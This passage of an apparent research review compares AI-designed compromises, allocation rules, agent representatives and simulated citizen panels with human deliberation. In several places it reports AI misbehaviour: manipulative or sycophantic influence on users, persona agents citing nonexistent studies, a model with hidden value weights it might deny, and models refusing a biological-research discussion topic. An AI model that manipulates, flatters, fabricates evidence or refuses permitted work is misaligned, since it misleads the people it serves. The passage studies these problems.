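| Second draft revised with similarity scores | 40% |

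Feedback from the similarity model clearly helped. According to Bhattacharyya and colleagues, asking Claude to score its own drafts barely improved them, so the benefit seems to depend on an outside measure. But the experiment included no compromises written by people, and the raters judged on behalf of someone else. The results therefore don't show whether people with a real stake would prefer an AI's compromise to a person's.

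A neutral draft also isn't necessarily a good compromise, since one that scores 0.2 against both views is as neutral as one that scores 0.8 against both, but satisfies nobody. In many of these conflicts, both sides can get what they want. For example, a park can have both streetlights and cameras. But on the Pareto front for liver allocation, any gain for one side requires some loss for the other.

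### Common ground or missing views

An AI can also influence a compromise by adding arguments that nobody in the group has raised. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues used discussions of two Dutch climate policies to compare this approach with a search for common ground. One would require homeowners to improve their buildings' energy performance, and the other would expand offshore wind power in the North Sea.

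Both AIs used the model DeepSeek-V4 and a library of evidence for and against the policies. The "supportive" AI summarised what the group agreed on, noted the remaining differences and suggested a compromise. The "deliberative" AI worked with persona agents based on a national survey of more than 12,000 people. It picked a kind of person whose views were missing from the discussion and raised that person's objections, with evidence.

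Sixteen master's students took part, in four groups of four. Each group discussed one policy with each AI for 15 minutes, and the AI intervened every three minutes. With the supportive AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. The clearest case was a group where three of four members had opposed the policy from the start. With the deliberative AI, most groups became more moderate. The students found the deliberative AI better at bringing in new arguments and the supportive AI better at finding common ground.

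Four groups are far too few to establish a difference, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than conclusive. The experiment had no human facilitator, so it compares two uses of AI rather than comparing AI with people.

The study is still useful for interpreting the Habermas Machine's results, because the two research teams would score the same change in opposite ways. If a group starts four to one in favour of a policy and ends five to nil, agreement rises from 60 points to 100 on the measure that Tessler and colleagues used, and the group is less divided. If the other members' views stay the same, the group's average opinion has also moved further in the direction it already leaned, which Xia and colleagues count as polarisation. Both scores are the same whether the fifth member heard a good argument or gave in to the majority.

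## Do AI-designed allocations do better than those people design or negotiate?

Choosing a budget or an allocation rule means deciding who gives up what, because whatever goes to one purpose is no longer available for another. A group can endorse a statement about lives and fairness without making that decision. Researchers have tested several AI-designed rules and budgets against alternatives. Some of those alternatives came from people, but in most cases the people did not deliberate first.

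### A rule trained to win votes

The clearest win for an AI-designed allocation comes from a money-sharing game. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) put players in groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same number, between 2 and 10. Everyone decided how many coins to pay into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund then grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players.

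The AI's rule had three standard rivals. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins for every coin a player put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their own coins that they contributed, so giving 2 coins out of 4 counts as much as giving 5 out of 10. As an invented example, suppose the richer player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the other three contribute all 4 of theirs. The 17 coins become 27.2, and the rules divide them as follows:

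| Rule | Payout to the richer player | Payout to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The richer player kept 5 coins, so the liberal egalitarian rule left them with 8.9, less than the 10 they would have had by contributing nothing. In the experiments, richer players did contribute less under this rule when the others had little, which left a smaller fund for everybody. Under the strict egalitarian rule, players could rely on others to pay, and contributions fell over time. A good rule therefore has to balance equality against the total amount the group earns.

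Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people played, then trained an AI on these virtual players to find a rule that would win as many of their votes as possible. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which to use in a final set of paid rounds. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically.

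The AI's rule won 66% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal games, where the three poorer players had 2 or 4 coins each, it won 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is not reliably different from half. The AI's rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but it gives players almost nothing unless they contribute about half their coins.

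The researchers also tested the AI against human referees. They trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In games where the three poorer players had 4 coins each, 62.4% of 244 new players preferred the AI. The human referees responded less to what players contributed, and they paid too little to poorer players who gave generously. They could remember earlier rounds, which the AI could not, but the AI had far more practice.

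These votes are good evidence up to a point, because the players had money at stake and didn't know who the referees were. But they probably voted largely on their own returns. In pilot games, the best predictor of a vote was how much a player had received relative to their coins. In an unequal game, three of the four voters are the poorer players, so a rule could in principle win by taking from the fourth. The researchers trained another AI on virtual players who only maximised their own earnings, and it adopted roughly that policy. But 57.2% of people preferred the original AI's rule. Under the new rule, the richer player soon stopped contributing, and the poorer players suffered too.

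The experiment did not involve deliberation, since each referee worked alone and the voters never discussed what a fair division would be. The 62.4% shows that this AI beat individuals with an hour's training. A panel of referees who discussed their decisions might have noticed that they were underpaying generous players.

### A simpler rule that players liked better

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, changed both the game and the AI's goal. In the new game, an allocator hands out units from a shared pool of up to 200 to four players. Each player keeps some and returns the rest, and the returned units grow by 40%. If players keep too much, the pool runs out. The AI's goal was to maximise the group's total earnings, without taking votes into account.

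A simple rule of equal shares encouraged players to keep their units, and the pool usually collapsed. A proportional rule, which gave more to players who had returned more in the last round, permanently shut out anyone who once returned nothing, because they then had no units to return. The AI also excluded such players, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It shared more equally when the pool was fuller. Groups under the AI earned about 150% more than groups under the proportional rule. Their earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient (0 means perfect equality) of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4.

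The researchers then turned what they had learned from the AI into a short formula. If R is the number of units in the pool, the new rule divides a fraction q of them equally and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned:

q = (R / 200)^22

When the pool is full, q is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. At 190 units q is about 0.32, and at 180 about 0.10, so the rule becomes almost fully proportional as soon as the pool runs slightly low.

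In a final comparison with 80 groups for each rule, a retrained AI produced higher total earnings and the formula produced more equal ones, so choosing between them requires a judgment about how much equality is worth. Players clearly preferred the formula, rating it fairer and easier to understand, though each group rated only the allocator it had played with. The instructions also explained how the formula worked but gave only the AI's objective, so some of the preference may come from the explanation. The researchers found the formula by studying the AI, so it is partly a product of the AI.

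Some AI systems take their trade-off from a designer's formula rather than a vote. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI Economist, which set taxes for simulated workers to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. Multiplying the two fixes how they trade off, so an outcome with half the productivity scores higher if equality more than doubles. If the AI's taxes score higher than the US federal tax schedule, that shows the AI is good at maximising this product in a simulation, but not that the product is the right thing to maximise.

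### Food donations in Pittsburgh

412 Food Rescue is a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations such as food pantries. Somebody has to decide which organisation gets each donation, and the fairest destination may be a long drive away. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year helping the people involved design an algorithm that makes these decisions (*WeBuildAI*, 2019).

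According to *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which describes the same project, the few dozen voters were representatives of donors and recipients, volunteers, and the nonprofit's employees. They built computer models of their own priorities. For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings by giving recipients points for their place in each one.

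Suppose five models rank three pantries to choose between them: a nearby one that is well supplied, a distant one that is short of food, and one in between. Two models rank them near, middle, distant. Two others rank them distant, middle, near, and the fifth ranks them middle, distant, near. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, the middle pantry wins with 6 points, ahead of the distant one with 5 and the near one with 4, although only one model ranked it first. The balance between fairness and driving therefore depends on the voting rule as well as on the stakeholders' priorities.

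Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of past donations. It distributed food more equitably than the nonprofit's human dispatchers did, without losing efficiency. This kind of result is strong because it doesn't depend on how much driving a fairer distribution is worth. But the records can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips the algorithm assigned.

The result also doesn't show that an AI makes better value judgments than people, since the priorities came from people. The algorithm may have done better because it applied the stakeholders' priorities consistently. Building the models exposed inconsistencies in how the organisation's managers made decisions. The participants trusted the algorithm and considered it fair, but they had helped to build it. Lee and colleagues also found that the method people use to build their models may influence the beliefs those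 models represent.

Later projects divide the work in a similar way. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), residents vote online on how to split a public budget between individual votes and broader areas of impact, and on how much weight each area gets. An algorithm then allocates the money. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that AI models contributed by different groups could vote on decisions, as the stakeholders' models did in Pittsburgh. The paper does not test this idea, and its own systems ran centrally.

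### Marine reserves in California

Marine reserves protect habitats but close some waters to fishing. When California passed its Marine Life Protection Act in 1999, less than 3% of state waters were in protected areas. According to *Designing a network of marine protected areas in California*, four regional planning processes with strong stakeholder involvement led to a network of 124 areas covering about 16% of state waters.

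For the central coast, researchers used the planning program Marxan to design reserves that met the official habitat targets with as little economic and social harm as possible. They used these designs to evaluate four networks that people had submitted. Ecotrust's *New research tests effectiveness of California's marine protected area design* reports that the networks designed by fishermen were the most efficient, because they met the habitat objectives with the lowest impact on fisheries.

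The software served as a benchmark for ranking the human proposals, so this finding doesn't show that people beat the optimiser. A direct comparison on the same measures would not have been very informative either, because the program searches for designs that do well on those measures. Fishermen know which waters they depend on and have good reason to keep them open, so it isn't surprising that their networks had a low impact on fisheries. It is more impressive that the networks also did well on habitats. Ecotrust credits both the fishermen's local knowledge and the software. A network that does well on both fisheries and habitats could still be difficult to enforce.

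### Why AI representatives moved from words to budgets

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which tested AI persona agents that each speak for one person in a group discussion. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, hope that such agents could join many more discussions than people have time for, including technical or confidential ones.

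They began with policies stated in words. A language model wrote life stories for imaginary people, and an agent interviewed each person and then argued on that person's behalf. Each agent sent one message per round, and another AI, the Policy Writer, revised a draft policy on how to govern swarms of AI agents. In 1,000 of these deliberations, the Policy Writer ended every discussion at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed.

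Such policies, like some of the Habermas Machine's statements, can be popular without settling a trade-off. Anthis and colleagues therefore switched to having the agents divide a budget between four priorities. For AI and privacy, these were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, data minimisation and personal ownership of data. Every extra point for one priority had to come from the others, and the outcomes varied more.

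The researchers then tested what gives an agent influence. They started 6,000 simulated deliberations and dropped 53 because a model refused to discuss biological research, which left 5,947. They varied the agents' instructions at random and measured how close the final budget came to what each imaginary person had wanted:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

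Suppose someone wants to split the budget 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25 for each priority. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers also helped, but less than stating them plainly. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the other four models, and Mistral-Large had less. Whether an agent relied on structured logic or personal stories made no significant difference.

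In the kind of deliberation that Habermas and Cohen describe, people should be moved by reasons. The last result doesn't show that good arguments failed, because a message can have a logical style without giving a good reason. The other results are more worrying, because message length and speaking order have nothing to do with how much a priority is worth. A person who instructed their agent well could get more of the budget than someone with an equally good case. Some people also have too much influence in human discussions, but the agents' instructions add a new way to get it. If everybody told their agents to write at length and concede little, the advantages might cancel out, or the agents might stop reaching compromises.

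### One person among four AI agents

Anthis and colleagues then tested the budget task on 746 people from a US online panel, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. They preregistered the experiment. Each participant tried three processes in random order:

- In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents, each playing an imaginary person.
- With an agent representative, an AI interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents.
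- With a single AI, the Policy Writer interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without any discussion, using four mock interviews with imaginary people as well.

The participants rated their satisfaction on a ten-point scale and answered questions about procedural justice, such as whether the process upheld ethical standards. The last column gives the difference from the single AI in standard deviations.

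| Process | Mean satisfaction | Procedural justice compared with single AI |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | 7.6 | +0.30 |
| Agent representative | 6.9 | +0.25 |
| Single AI | 6.1 | – |

People were more satisfied when they spoke for themselves, but they didn't rate this as significantly fairer than having an agent. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in procedural justice ran from −0.01 to 0.12, so any advantage for direct discussion is probably small. Both processes did significantly better than the single AI.

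Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure fits the results of the questionnaire people completed after each process. The agents closed only a little over half of the gap on the ten-point scale (0.8 of 1.5 points) and about 40% of it on ratings taken during the process.

The name "direct discussion" is misleading, because the participant was the only human in it. An AI also wrote the budget in all three processes. The experiment therefore didn't test any group of people, and the score of 7.6 doesn't show how a mini-public or a negotiation would do. Other people might be more persuasive than the AI agents, or more tiring. One participant found it hard to keep up with the agents at first, which might not happen in a human group. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare the agents with a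 discussion among humans, but they had to imagine the human discussion.

The experiment also didn't show which process produced the best budgets. The ratings are evidence of how people experienced each process, which matters under a procedural standard, but an outcome standard would require someone to assess the budgets directly. Participants revised their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 points after direct discussion and 13.9 points after the agents' discussion, but those revisions weren't necessarily improvements.

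Judging agents by user satisfaction may even reward the wrong behaviour. Participants whose agents were less cooperative and argued harder for them liked being represented more, compared with direct discussion. One participant with a more accommodating agent complained that it had been "steamrolled". But less cooperative agents had more influence on the budget in the simulations, so a company that designed agents to please their users might make compromise harder for everybody. Manipulation is a related danger, and 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about it.

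### Comparing AI advice with legislation

A cheaper way to test an AI is to compare its advice with decisions people have already made. Koshy and Mordue (2025), in *Strengthening democracy*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, transcripts of debates on three Canadian bills. They asked it for three conservative and three liberal policies based on each debate, then compared these with the bills' contents.

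For a bill on forced labour in supply chains, the AI proposed support for victims, consumer education and direct liability for executives. The bill mainly required companies to report on their supply chains, but the AI didn't recommend the public registry of those reports, which is central to the bill. For a climate bill, it recommended economic impact assessments but left out the advisory body the bill set up. For a bill on online news, it recommended both lighter and stricter regulation. Koshy and Mordue regard this as an accurate picture of a divided debate, but a legislature has to choose one or the other.

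Koshy and Mordue conclude that the AI is better at capturing the main tensions in a debate than at designing the mechanisms of a law. That seems reasonable, but they judged the match themselves, and the bills aren't an independent benchmark because the AI had read politicians arguing about them. The AI's extra proposals don't show that it did better either. Parliament may have overlooked support for victims, or left it out because of costs or legal obstacles that nobody mentioned in the debate. Koshy and Mordue accept that the AI couldn't take account of such constraints.

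A closer match would not have shown that the AI was better than Parliament. Agreement with people can show that an AI understands what they want or has copied them, but an AI scored on agreement can at best equal them. If a mini-public mistakenly adopted liver rule C, an AI that also proposed C would get full marks, while one that proposed B, which dominates C, would get none.

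## Can past or simulated deliberations replace a live human comparison?

Convening a new group of citizens for every AI proposal would be slow and expensive. Two cheaper options are to reuse the results of past deliberations and to simulate new ones with language models playing the citizens.

### Chatbot conversations and deliberative polls

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 deliberative polls. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four American polls from 2019 to 2023 to judge how AI models influence their users. People disagree about which political views an AI should encourage, but they may agree that a balanced discussion is a legitimate way to change someone's mind. It therefore counts in a chatbot's favour if it shifts people's views in the same direction as such a discussion.

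The experiment involved 4,088 Americans from an online panel. Each person rated proposals on one of 12 topics, chatted with one of six models for about ten minutes and then rated the proposals again. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The 65 proposals came from the polls and covered taxes, benefits, voting, energy and chatbot design. A quarter of the participants talked to their chatbot about travel instead, which let the researchers separate the effect of discussing the topic from the effect of using a chatbot.

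Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support in the conversations too. If the two were unrelated, an association this strong would appear about 2% of the time for the questions on US policy and 1% for those on chatbots. The travel group showed no such association. The six models had very similar effects on people's views, although participants rated some much more enjoyable or accurate than others.

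The conversations didn't bring people closer together, however. In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale. After the conversations with AI, it was practically unchanged (+0.03). The overall spread of opinion fell in the polls and rose slightly after the conversations, though the rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than people with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear, but they didn't test this explanation.

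DeliberationBench measures influence on people's views rather than the quality of a proposed trade-off, and none of the models had to propose a policy. Participants rated each proposal separately, so the same person could support free college tuition, a savings bond for every newborn and $1,000 a month for every adult without saying what to give up. Suppose a chatbot's users moved towards liver rule B, as the participants in a deliberative poll had. If someone then asked the chatbot for a rule, it might still recommend rule C, which B dominates.

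Hewitt and colleagues warn developers not to use the benchmark as a training target. A model could produce the same changes of opinion as a poll through a very different process, so rewarding only the result might produce a manipulative model. The benchmark would also penalise a model that had a better influence than the poll, for example by giving users accurate information that moved them the other way. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences between the model and the poll one by one.

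Past polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Records also exist only for questions a panel has already considered, which rules out most new proposals.

### Simulated citizens

In principle, a simulation can address any question. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test so far in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They used six models, including the recent GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, to check whether persona agents hold the opinions of the people they represent, whether they respond to one another, and whether they change their minds as a real panel did.

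For the first check, they gave 640 fictional Koreans a life story each and asked them eight policy questions from national surveys. Some questions were trade-offs between objectives that have no common measure. For example, 68% of survey respondents put environmental protection ahead of economic growth, compared with 90% of the personas run on GPT-6-sol. The average gap between personas and respondents over all eight questions was 31 percentage points for GPT-6-sol and ranged from 23 to 31 across the six models. The gap was about the same when the personas had only basic demographic details and no life story.

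The personas were also too similar to each other. Jang and colleagues compared pairs matched on sex, age group, education and region on three of the environmental questions. Two matched people picked the same first and second choices 4% to 8% of the time, while two matched GPT-6-sol personas did so 46% to 47% of the time. A simulated panel could therefore make a divisive trade-off look much easier than it is.

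For the second check, groups of six agents debated these questions for three rounds, usually starting with three on each side. The researchers then repeated the debates as *sealed monologues*, in which each agent could see only its own earlier messages. Depending on the model, 41% to 50% of agents changed sides in the debates, and 39% to 44% did in the monologues. In five of the six models, the average final split was almost the same in both versions. Individual groups differed more, so the other agents had some effect, but most of the changes didn't depend on hearing from them.

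Adding one line to the prompt that reminded agents which side they started on had a larger effect. The share of GPT-6-sol agents that switched sides fell from 48% to zero, and in the other models it fell to between 1% and 15%. A researcher could therefore make a simulated public look open-minded or stubborn by removing or adding one sentence.

### The Shin-Kori reactors

The third check used a real decision. In 2017, a South Korean citizen panel considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers drew the panel from people who had answered a first survey. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of that survey, giving each agent a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The respondents they used matched the panel's mix of ages, sexes and initial opinions.

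The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then debated in 83 groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

| | At the start | After information | After deliberation | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
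| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

Support for resuming construction stayed at about 59% in the real panel during its three-day session, and the panel recommended resuming. The simulations from all six models ended with a majority for halting construction, so a government that relied on any of them would have expected informed citizens to favor halting it. The final gaps of 10 to 29 points are too large to explain by sampling error.

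The table's percentages leave out undecided members, so they understate how much the panel's opinions changed. The undecided share fell from 35.8% of the panel at the start to 3.3% at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%, so the balance between the two sides hardly changed.

When Jang and colleagues asked them directly, all six models correctly recalled that the panel had recommended resuming. Giving the plant a fictional name and removing the date didn't help, since no model came more than 2 points closer to the real result.

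One reason for the failure may be that the agents discounted what their peers said. The researchers showed agents an argument against their current position and varied only its stated source. Among GPT-6-sol agents, 74.5% switched sides when the argument had no stated source, 18.1% when it was attributed to "another participant", and 92.6% when it was labeled as the agent's own last message. All six models gave other participants' arguments less weight than unattributed ones, even though those arguments are supposed to distinguish deliberation from private reflection.

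Defenders of simulation could fairly object that this one left out too much. The agents had five facts about each person and two short summaries, while the real panel had study materials, expert presentations, question-and-answer sessions and moderators. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Richer profiles might help, but the one addition that Jang and colleagues tried was not encouraging. When they told the agents how the real respondents had first answered, five of the six models ended with a slight majority for resuming, but most of this improvement came from agents adopting the side they had been given.

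### A second test, in the United States

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) found similar problems with five other models. The study based 526 personas on participants in America in One Room, the 2019 deliberative poll, and gave them balanced briefing material. Five of the questions measured views of the opposing party. On a scale from 0 to 10, the real participants became less hostile by 0.21 points, while GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile by 0.50 points. The personas from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real participants, and DeepSeek V3's hardly changed.

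GPT-5.1 did better on trade-offs between policies than on hostility to a party, but its personas still moved in the opposite direction from people on 12 of the 47 policy questions.

A control experiment makes it doubtful that the personas responded to the briefing as people would. When the researchers replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, the personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became 0.75 points less hostile to the other party, more than three times the change among people who had spent days discussing politics.

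The personas had only read, whereas the real participants had also deliberated, so Wali and Tayyab ran an exploratory version in which agents also saw each other's answers. GPT-5.1 then moved in the wrong direction on one of the five questions about the other party, down from four, but Gemini's exaggeration grew from 6.5 to 18 times the human change. Because a change that helps one model can make another worse, they recommend checking any simulation against a small real poll on the same subject. This is sensible, though running a real poll gives up part of the saving from simulation.

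Judging an AI's proposal against a simulated panel is also circular. In most of the Korean debates, groups ended at nearly the same position whether they started unanimously on one side, unanimously on the other or evenly split. That position was on the side most personas had chosen before any debate. If a model proposed liver rule D and a panel of agents run on the same model endorsed it, the endorsement might only reflect the model's own leaning.

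### High scores for a discussion nobody heard

Scoring the quality of the discussion might reveal a bad simulation. Jang and colleagues had two other AI models score both the GPT-6-sol debates and the sealed monologues on three measures from the Discourse Quality Index, which rates how people argue.

| | Justification (0–3) | Common good (0–2) | Respect (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 1.95 | 1.34 | 1.25 |
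| Sealed monologue | 2.15 | 1.43 | 1.28 |

The monologues scored slightly higher on all three measures, although the agents in them could not hear each other. Debates in which no agent changed sides scored much higher on respect than debates in which many did (1.95 against 1.25), and somewhat higher on how often agents responded to a specific earlier point.

These scores are imprecise. When two of the researchers coded a sample of the messages by hand, their agreement on justification was only 0.19, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Even if the scores were precise, a high one would be no evidence that a simulation had predicted what the public would decide, because a language model can write a respectful, well-argued message without having been influenced by anyone.

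### Finding arguments instead of predicting verdicts

A simulation that can't predict a panel's verdict might still help people prepare for a real panel. Before a mini-public on liver allocation, organisers could run simulated debates and look for objections their briefing material had missed. In the Korean debates, the average number of distinct reasons an agent gave rose from 2.3 in its first message to 4.1 by the end, and about three-quarters of agents gave reasons for both sides. Jang and colleagues suggest this use but could not test it, because their surveys record people's opinions but not their arguments.

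Several systems aim to map disagreements in this way. The one with the most detailed demonstration is ADEPT, which Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, used to stage two debates about a hospital system with 32 ventilators for 58 patients. Six personas, each with an ethical theory or a professional role, chose between four rules:

- give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, and withdraw them for reallocation if the outlook worsens
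- rank patients by prognosis and settle ties with a lottery that favours deprived areas and health service staff
- allocate once by prognosis, and never withdraw a ventilator for another patient's benefit
- follow the first rule, but with extra points for essential workers

Both panels chose the lottery by four votes to two. For the second debate, Zohny replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser. Three of the four personas who took part in both debates changed their votes. The nurse and the consequentialist (who judges rules by their results) switched from the first rule to the lottery, and the virtue ethicist switched from the lottery to the third rule.

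Zohny concludes that the choice of panel members can change both the arguments and the coalitions. This is plausible, but he reports only one debate for each panel, run at a setting that makes a model's answers vary. Some votes might have changed if he had run the first panel again. Jang and colleagues found that asking GPT-6-sol agents the same question again, without any discussion, changed 16% of their answers.

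The factual claims made in the debates also need checking. The consequentialist persona justified its new vote partly by claiming that the lottery's benefits for public trust, legal risk and staffing were worth about 75 years of healthy life. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny admits that personas sometimes cited studies that don't exist or got such figures wrong. He describes ADEPT as a laboratory, not an oracle. He proposes giving personas access to real evidence, letting them bargain over new policies and adding human experts to the panel, but these changes are still untested, as is the system's value to an actual ethics committee.

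*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) goes further in treating disagreement as a result worth reporting. In its method, a language model first proposes a list of stakeholders, each with a demographic profile and a value system. The stakeholders then debate, and an objection counts as conceded if nobody answers it. Finally, the system assesses the resulting proposals under several value systems instead of combining them into one score. This suits incommensurable objectives, since the report can show that rule A does best by one standard and rule D by another. But the output depends heavily on the initial list, because later steps can't recover the objections of a group it leaves out, such as rural patients.

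The developers ran KITA AI on past policy debates, with web searches limited to dates before the decision, and changed details of the scenarios to check that the system wasn't just repeating a memorized outcome. They report no results from either exercise. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that the system's output is not a consultation with the population.

*OMOUAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the user debates a policy with simulated stakeholders, experts or devil's advocates, and can challenge or revise any argument. The system labels each argument as a claim about the present, a prediction or a value judgment. For example, "Rule A would result in 20 fewer deaths than B" is a prediction, while "a smaller regional gap isn't worth those deaths" is a value judgment. A user could therefore see which disagreements better data might resolve.

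OmouAI then calculates a strength between 0 and 1 for each argument, based on its starting score and the arguments for and against it. The formula guarantees that a user's contribution moves the verdict in the direction the user intends. This makes the verdict easy to contest, though it may also let a persistent user change it substantially. Vasileiou and colleagues report no study with users, so they have not shown that the system improves anyone's judgment.

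Habermolt, a public website, differs from these systems because its agents speak for real people. Each agent interviews its user, writes opinions for them and ranks possible group statements. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) report on 140 deliberations to which 159 agents contributed 2,404 opinions. When agents joined a discussion on their own initiative, their opinions were more alike than when they had first interviewed their users on the topic (an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 means identical). In one discussion, 36 of 54 such opinions opened with the same four words. The size of the difference is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but agents that sound alike are poor at revealing disagreement.

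Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. The website's method, in which agents write and rank the candidates, gave the statements that best represented the agents' views. A single model told to be specific gave the statements that a policymaker could most easily act on. But AI judges made these assessments, so the results don't show what the users would have thought.

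Users can correct what their agents say, but only 8 of the 91 who submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Low and colleagues also leave open whether people change their own views when agents deliberate for them, since the users are absent from most of the discussion.

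## Which measures can compare trade-offs without a common scale?

Comparing an AI's proposed rule with a panel's requires a measure, and every measure assumes something about how the objectives relate. The measures that assume least leave the most options unranked. The four invented liver rules show what each assumption adds. Rule A results in 400 deaths a year and a regional gap of 20 points, B in 420 deaths and 12 points, C in 430 and 14, and D in 460 and 5.

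### Dominance and implied weights

Dominance assumes only that fewer deaths and a smaller gap are both good. That is enough to rank a panel's B above an AI's C, but not to rank A, B and D against each other.

Even the verdict on C depends on the accuracy of the forecasts and the choice of objectives. An error of 15 deaths could reverse B's advantage on mortality. If transport time also counted, and C had the shortest journeys, B would no longer dominate C. A supporter of almost any proposal can protect it by adding an objective on which it does well.

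Proposing one of the remaining rules implies a range for w, the number of extra deaths worth accepting to narrow the gap by one point. The range is at most 2.5 for A, between 2.5 and about 5.7 for B, and above about 5.7 for D.

We can check each proposal against the range of w that stakeholders say they accept, such as 3 to 5, which only B fits. The same check works for an AI's proposal and a panel's, and nobody has to name an exact w. But it would reject a compromise that no weight makes best, such as B if it led to 435 deaths, even if a panel preferred it to either extreme.

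Researchers already infer weights from the choices of language models. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) describes a way to do this for travel. Researchers ask a language model to choose between journeys with different times and costs, then use a statistical model to estimate the monetary value of travel time implied by its choices. They can then compare this estimate with established values for people.

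*Utility Engineering* (2025) applies a similar idea to lives. It found that GPT-4o's choices implied a much lower value for lives in the United States than in China, and a lower value for lives in China than in Pakistan. The same model might deny these preferences if asked directly. A developer who only asked an AI how it weighs values could therefore miss the weights implied by its proposals.

These exchange rates are less reliable than they look. Wang's objection to learning values from choices applies to them, because even an arbitrary choice between A and D would produce a rate. The rate may also vary with the prompt. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), which tested how models trade money against inconveniences such as a longer route, found that changing the description of the user could make a major difference. Some variation is reasonable, because £10 matters more to a poor person than to a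 rich one, but a change in the implied value of a death would be much harder to justify.

### Regret in deaths and in points

When nobody can agree on w, a cautious authority might look for a rule that never does very badly. A rule's regret at a given weight is the difference between its score and the best score available at that weight. At w = 8, A scores 560 and the best rule, D, scores 500, so A's regret is 60.

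| Rule | Regret at w = 1 | Regret at w = 4 | Regret at w = 8 | Largest, in deaths | Largest, in points of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12 | 60 | 60 | **7.5** |
| B | 12 | 0 | 16 | **16** | 12 |
| C | 24 | 18 | 42 | 42 | 24 |
| D | 45 | 12 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

If we measure regret in deaths, as the scores do, B is the safest rule because its regret is never more than 16. We could just as well measure regret in points of the regional gap by dividing each figure by w. A's 60 deaths at w = 8 then become 7.5 points, and B's 12 deaths at w = 1 become 12 points. This makes A the safest rule, even though the facts and weights are the same.

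The reversal happens because finding the largest regret means comparing a loss at w = 8 with a loss at w = 1. Measuring regret in deaths assumes that a death matters equally on both views, while measuring it in points assumes the same of a point. These assumptions can't both hold, because the two views differ on how many deaths a point is worth. Choosing a unit therefore assumes the common scale that the objectives lack.

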